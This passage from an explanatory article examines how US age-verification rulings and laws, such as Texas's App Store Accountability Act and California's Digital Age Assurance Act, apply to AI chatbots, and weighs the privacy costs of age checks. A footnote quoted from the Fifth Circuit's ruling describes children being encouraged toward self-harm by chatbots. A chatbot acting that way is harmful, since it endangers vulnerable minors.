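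This time the majority applied *intermediate scrutiny*, an easier test. A law passes if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to material that is obscene for their age, so a state may require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law directly burdens speech adults have a right to see, and that Texas should have had to show it could not protect children in a less restrictive way.

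The majority's reasoning applies poorly to chatbots, because most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for minors to read. A 16-year-old has a right to information about history, religion or birth control. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let states create new categories of speech that children may not see. An age check for a general assistant would also burden adults seeking help with a tax form, not just those looking for pornography.

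The ruling should help states more in regulating chatbots built for erotic roleplay, which resemble the sites in the Texas case. Rules for chatbots that offer friendship or emotional support fall in between. A state could argue that it is regulating a product's design rather than its speech, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech.

### App stores and operating systems

Texas has gone further with a law that covers every kind of app. Its App Store Accountability Act requires stores such as Apple's and Google's to verify users' ages with "commercially reasonable" methods and to link each minor's account to a parent's. Minors need a parent's permission for every download and purchase, and developers must give their apps age ratings, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. Developers can ask the store for a user's age range,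 using software that Apple and Google built before the law was due to take effect in January 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*.

Judge Robert Pitman blocked Texas's app store age verification law in December 2025. He found that it restricts speech based on content and likely violates the First Amendment, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025). One of his reasons was that the law exempts some apps, such as those for emergency services and college admissions tests, from its parental consent rules.

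The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the Texas law take effect on June 4, 2026, while the case continues. Its ruling, *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), treats an app listing as an offer of a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Laws on commercial speech face at most intermediate scrutiny, and the judges thought Texas would probably pass that test. They also doubted that the law regulates speech at all. A footnote quotes a brief that describes children being "encouraged toward self-harm by chatbots" inside apps that stores present as safe for young teenagers.

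The order is a preliminary judgment about who is likely to win. Its logic is also open to challenge, since a state could not require every teenager to get a parent's permission before buying a book merely because the sale is a transaction. Goldman, who opposes all laws that require people to prove their age online, objects in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that the court first lifted the block without giving reasons.

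The decision only partly helps defenders of chatbot laws. Opening a chatbot account also involves accepting terms of service and sharing personal data, so a state could call it a transaction. But a law that limits what the chatbot may discuss afterward regulates the conversation itself.

California chose a less intrusive approach that doesn't require a document or a face scan. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, as Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, requires operating systems from January 2027 to ask for the user's age during device setup and tell apps which of four age bands the user is in. A parent who sets up a child's phone can enter the correct age, but a teenager who sets up their own can lie. Both states' laws focus on apps, so a teenager may avoid the age signal by opening a chatbot's website in a browser.

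### Privacy, anonymity and the replies

The main objection to age checks is that adults have to give up information so that companies can identify children. This matters more for chatbots than for most websites because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble. If the company also has a driver's license on file, a leak or a subpoena could connect those conversations to a name. Some people will stop asking sensitive questions even if nothing leaks. Adults without identification may lose access.

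Supporters reply that shops have long checked identification for alcohol, and that many users have already given chatbot companies an email address, a phone number or a credit card. The comparison with shops is weak, because a clerk who checks a license doesn't keep a copy or hear about the customer's private life. The point about existing data is stronger for paying subscribers than for people who use a chatbot without an account.

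Companies can check age without learning who someone is by using face estimation on the user's device or cryptographic proofs, if these work as designed. But users can't easily confirm that a company has deleted an image. Biometric Update reported a warning in the Australian trial's preliminary findings that some vendors were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how individuals had verified their age. A law could address this by banning retention, requiring outside audits and applying both rules to appeals.

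Age inference doesn't require documents, but it raises a different privacy problem because the company has to examine the behavior of every user, including adults, to guess who is a child. A company that reads conversations for signs that a user is a child could use the same analysis for advertising unless a law or contract forbids it.

Legislators can also reduce the need for age checks by applying some rules to all users. For example, a company doesn't have to know anyone's age to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for suicide. Companies would then need age checks only for restrictions that adults would reasonably resent, such as a ban on romantic roleplay.
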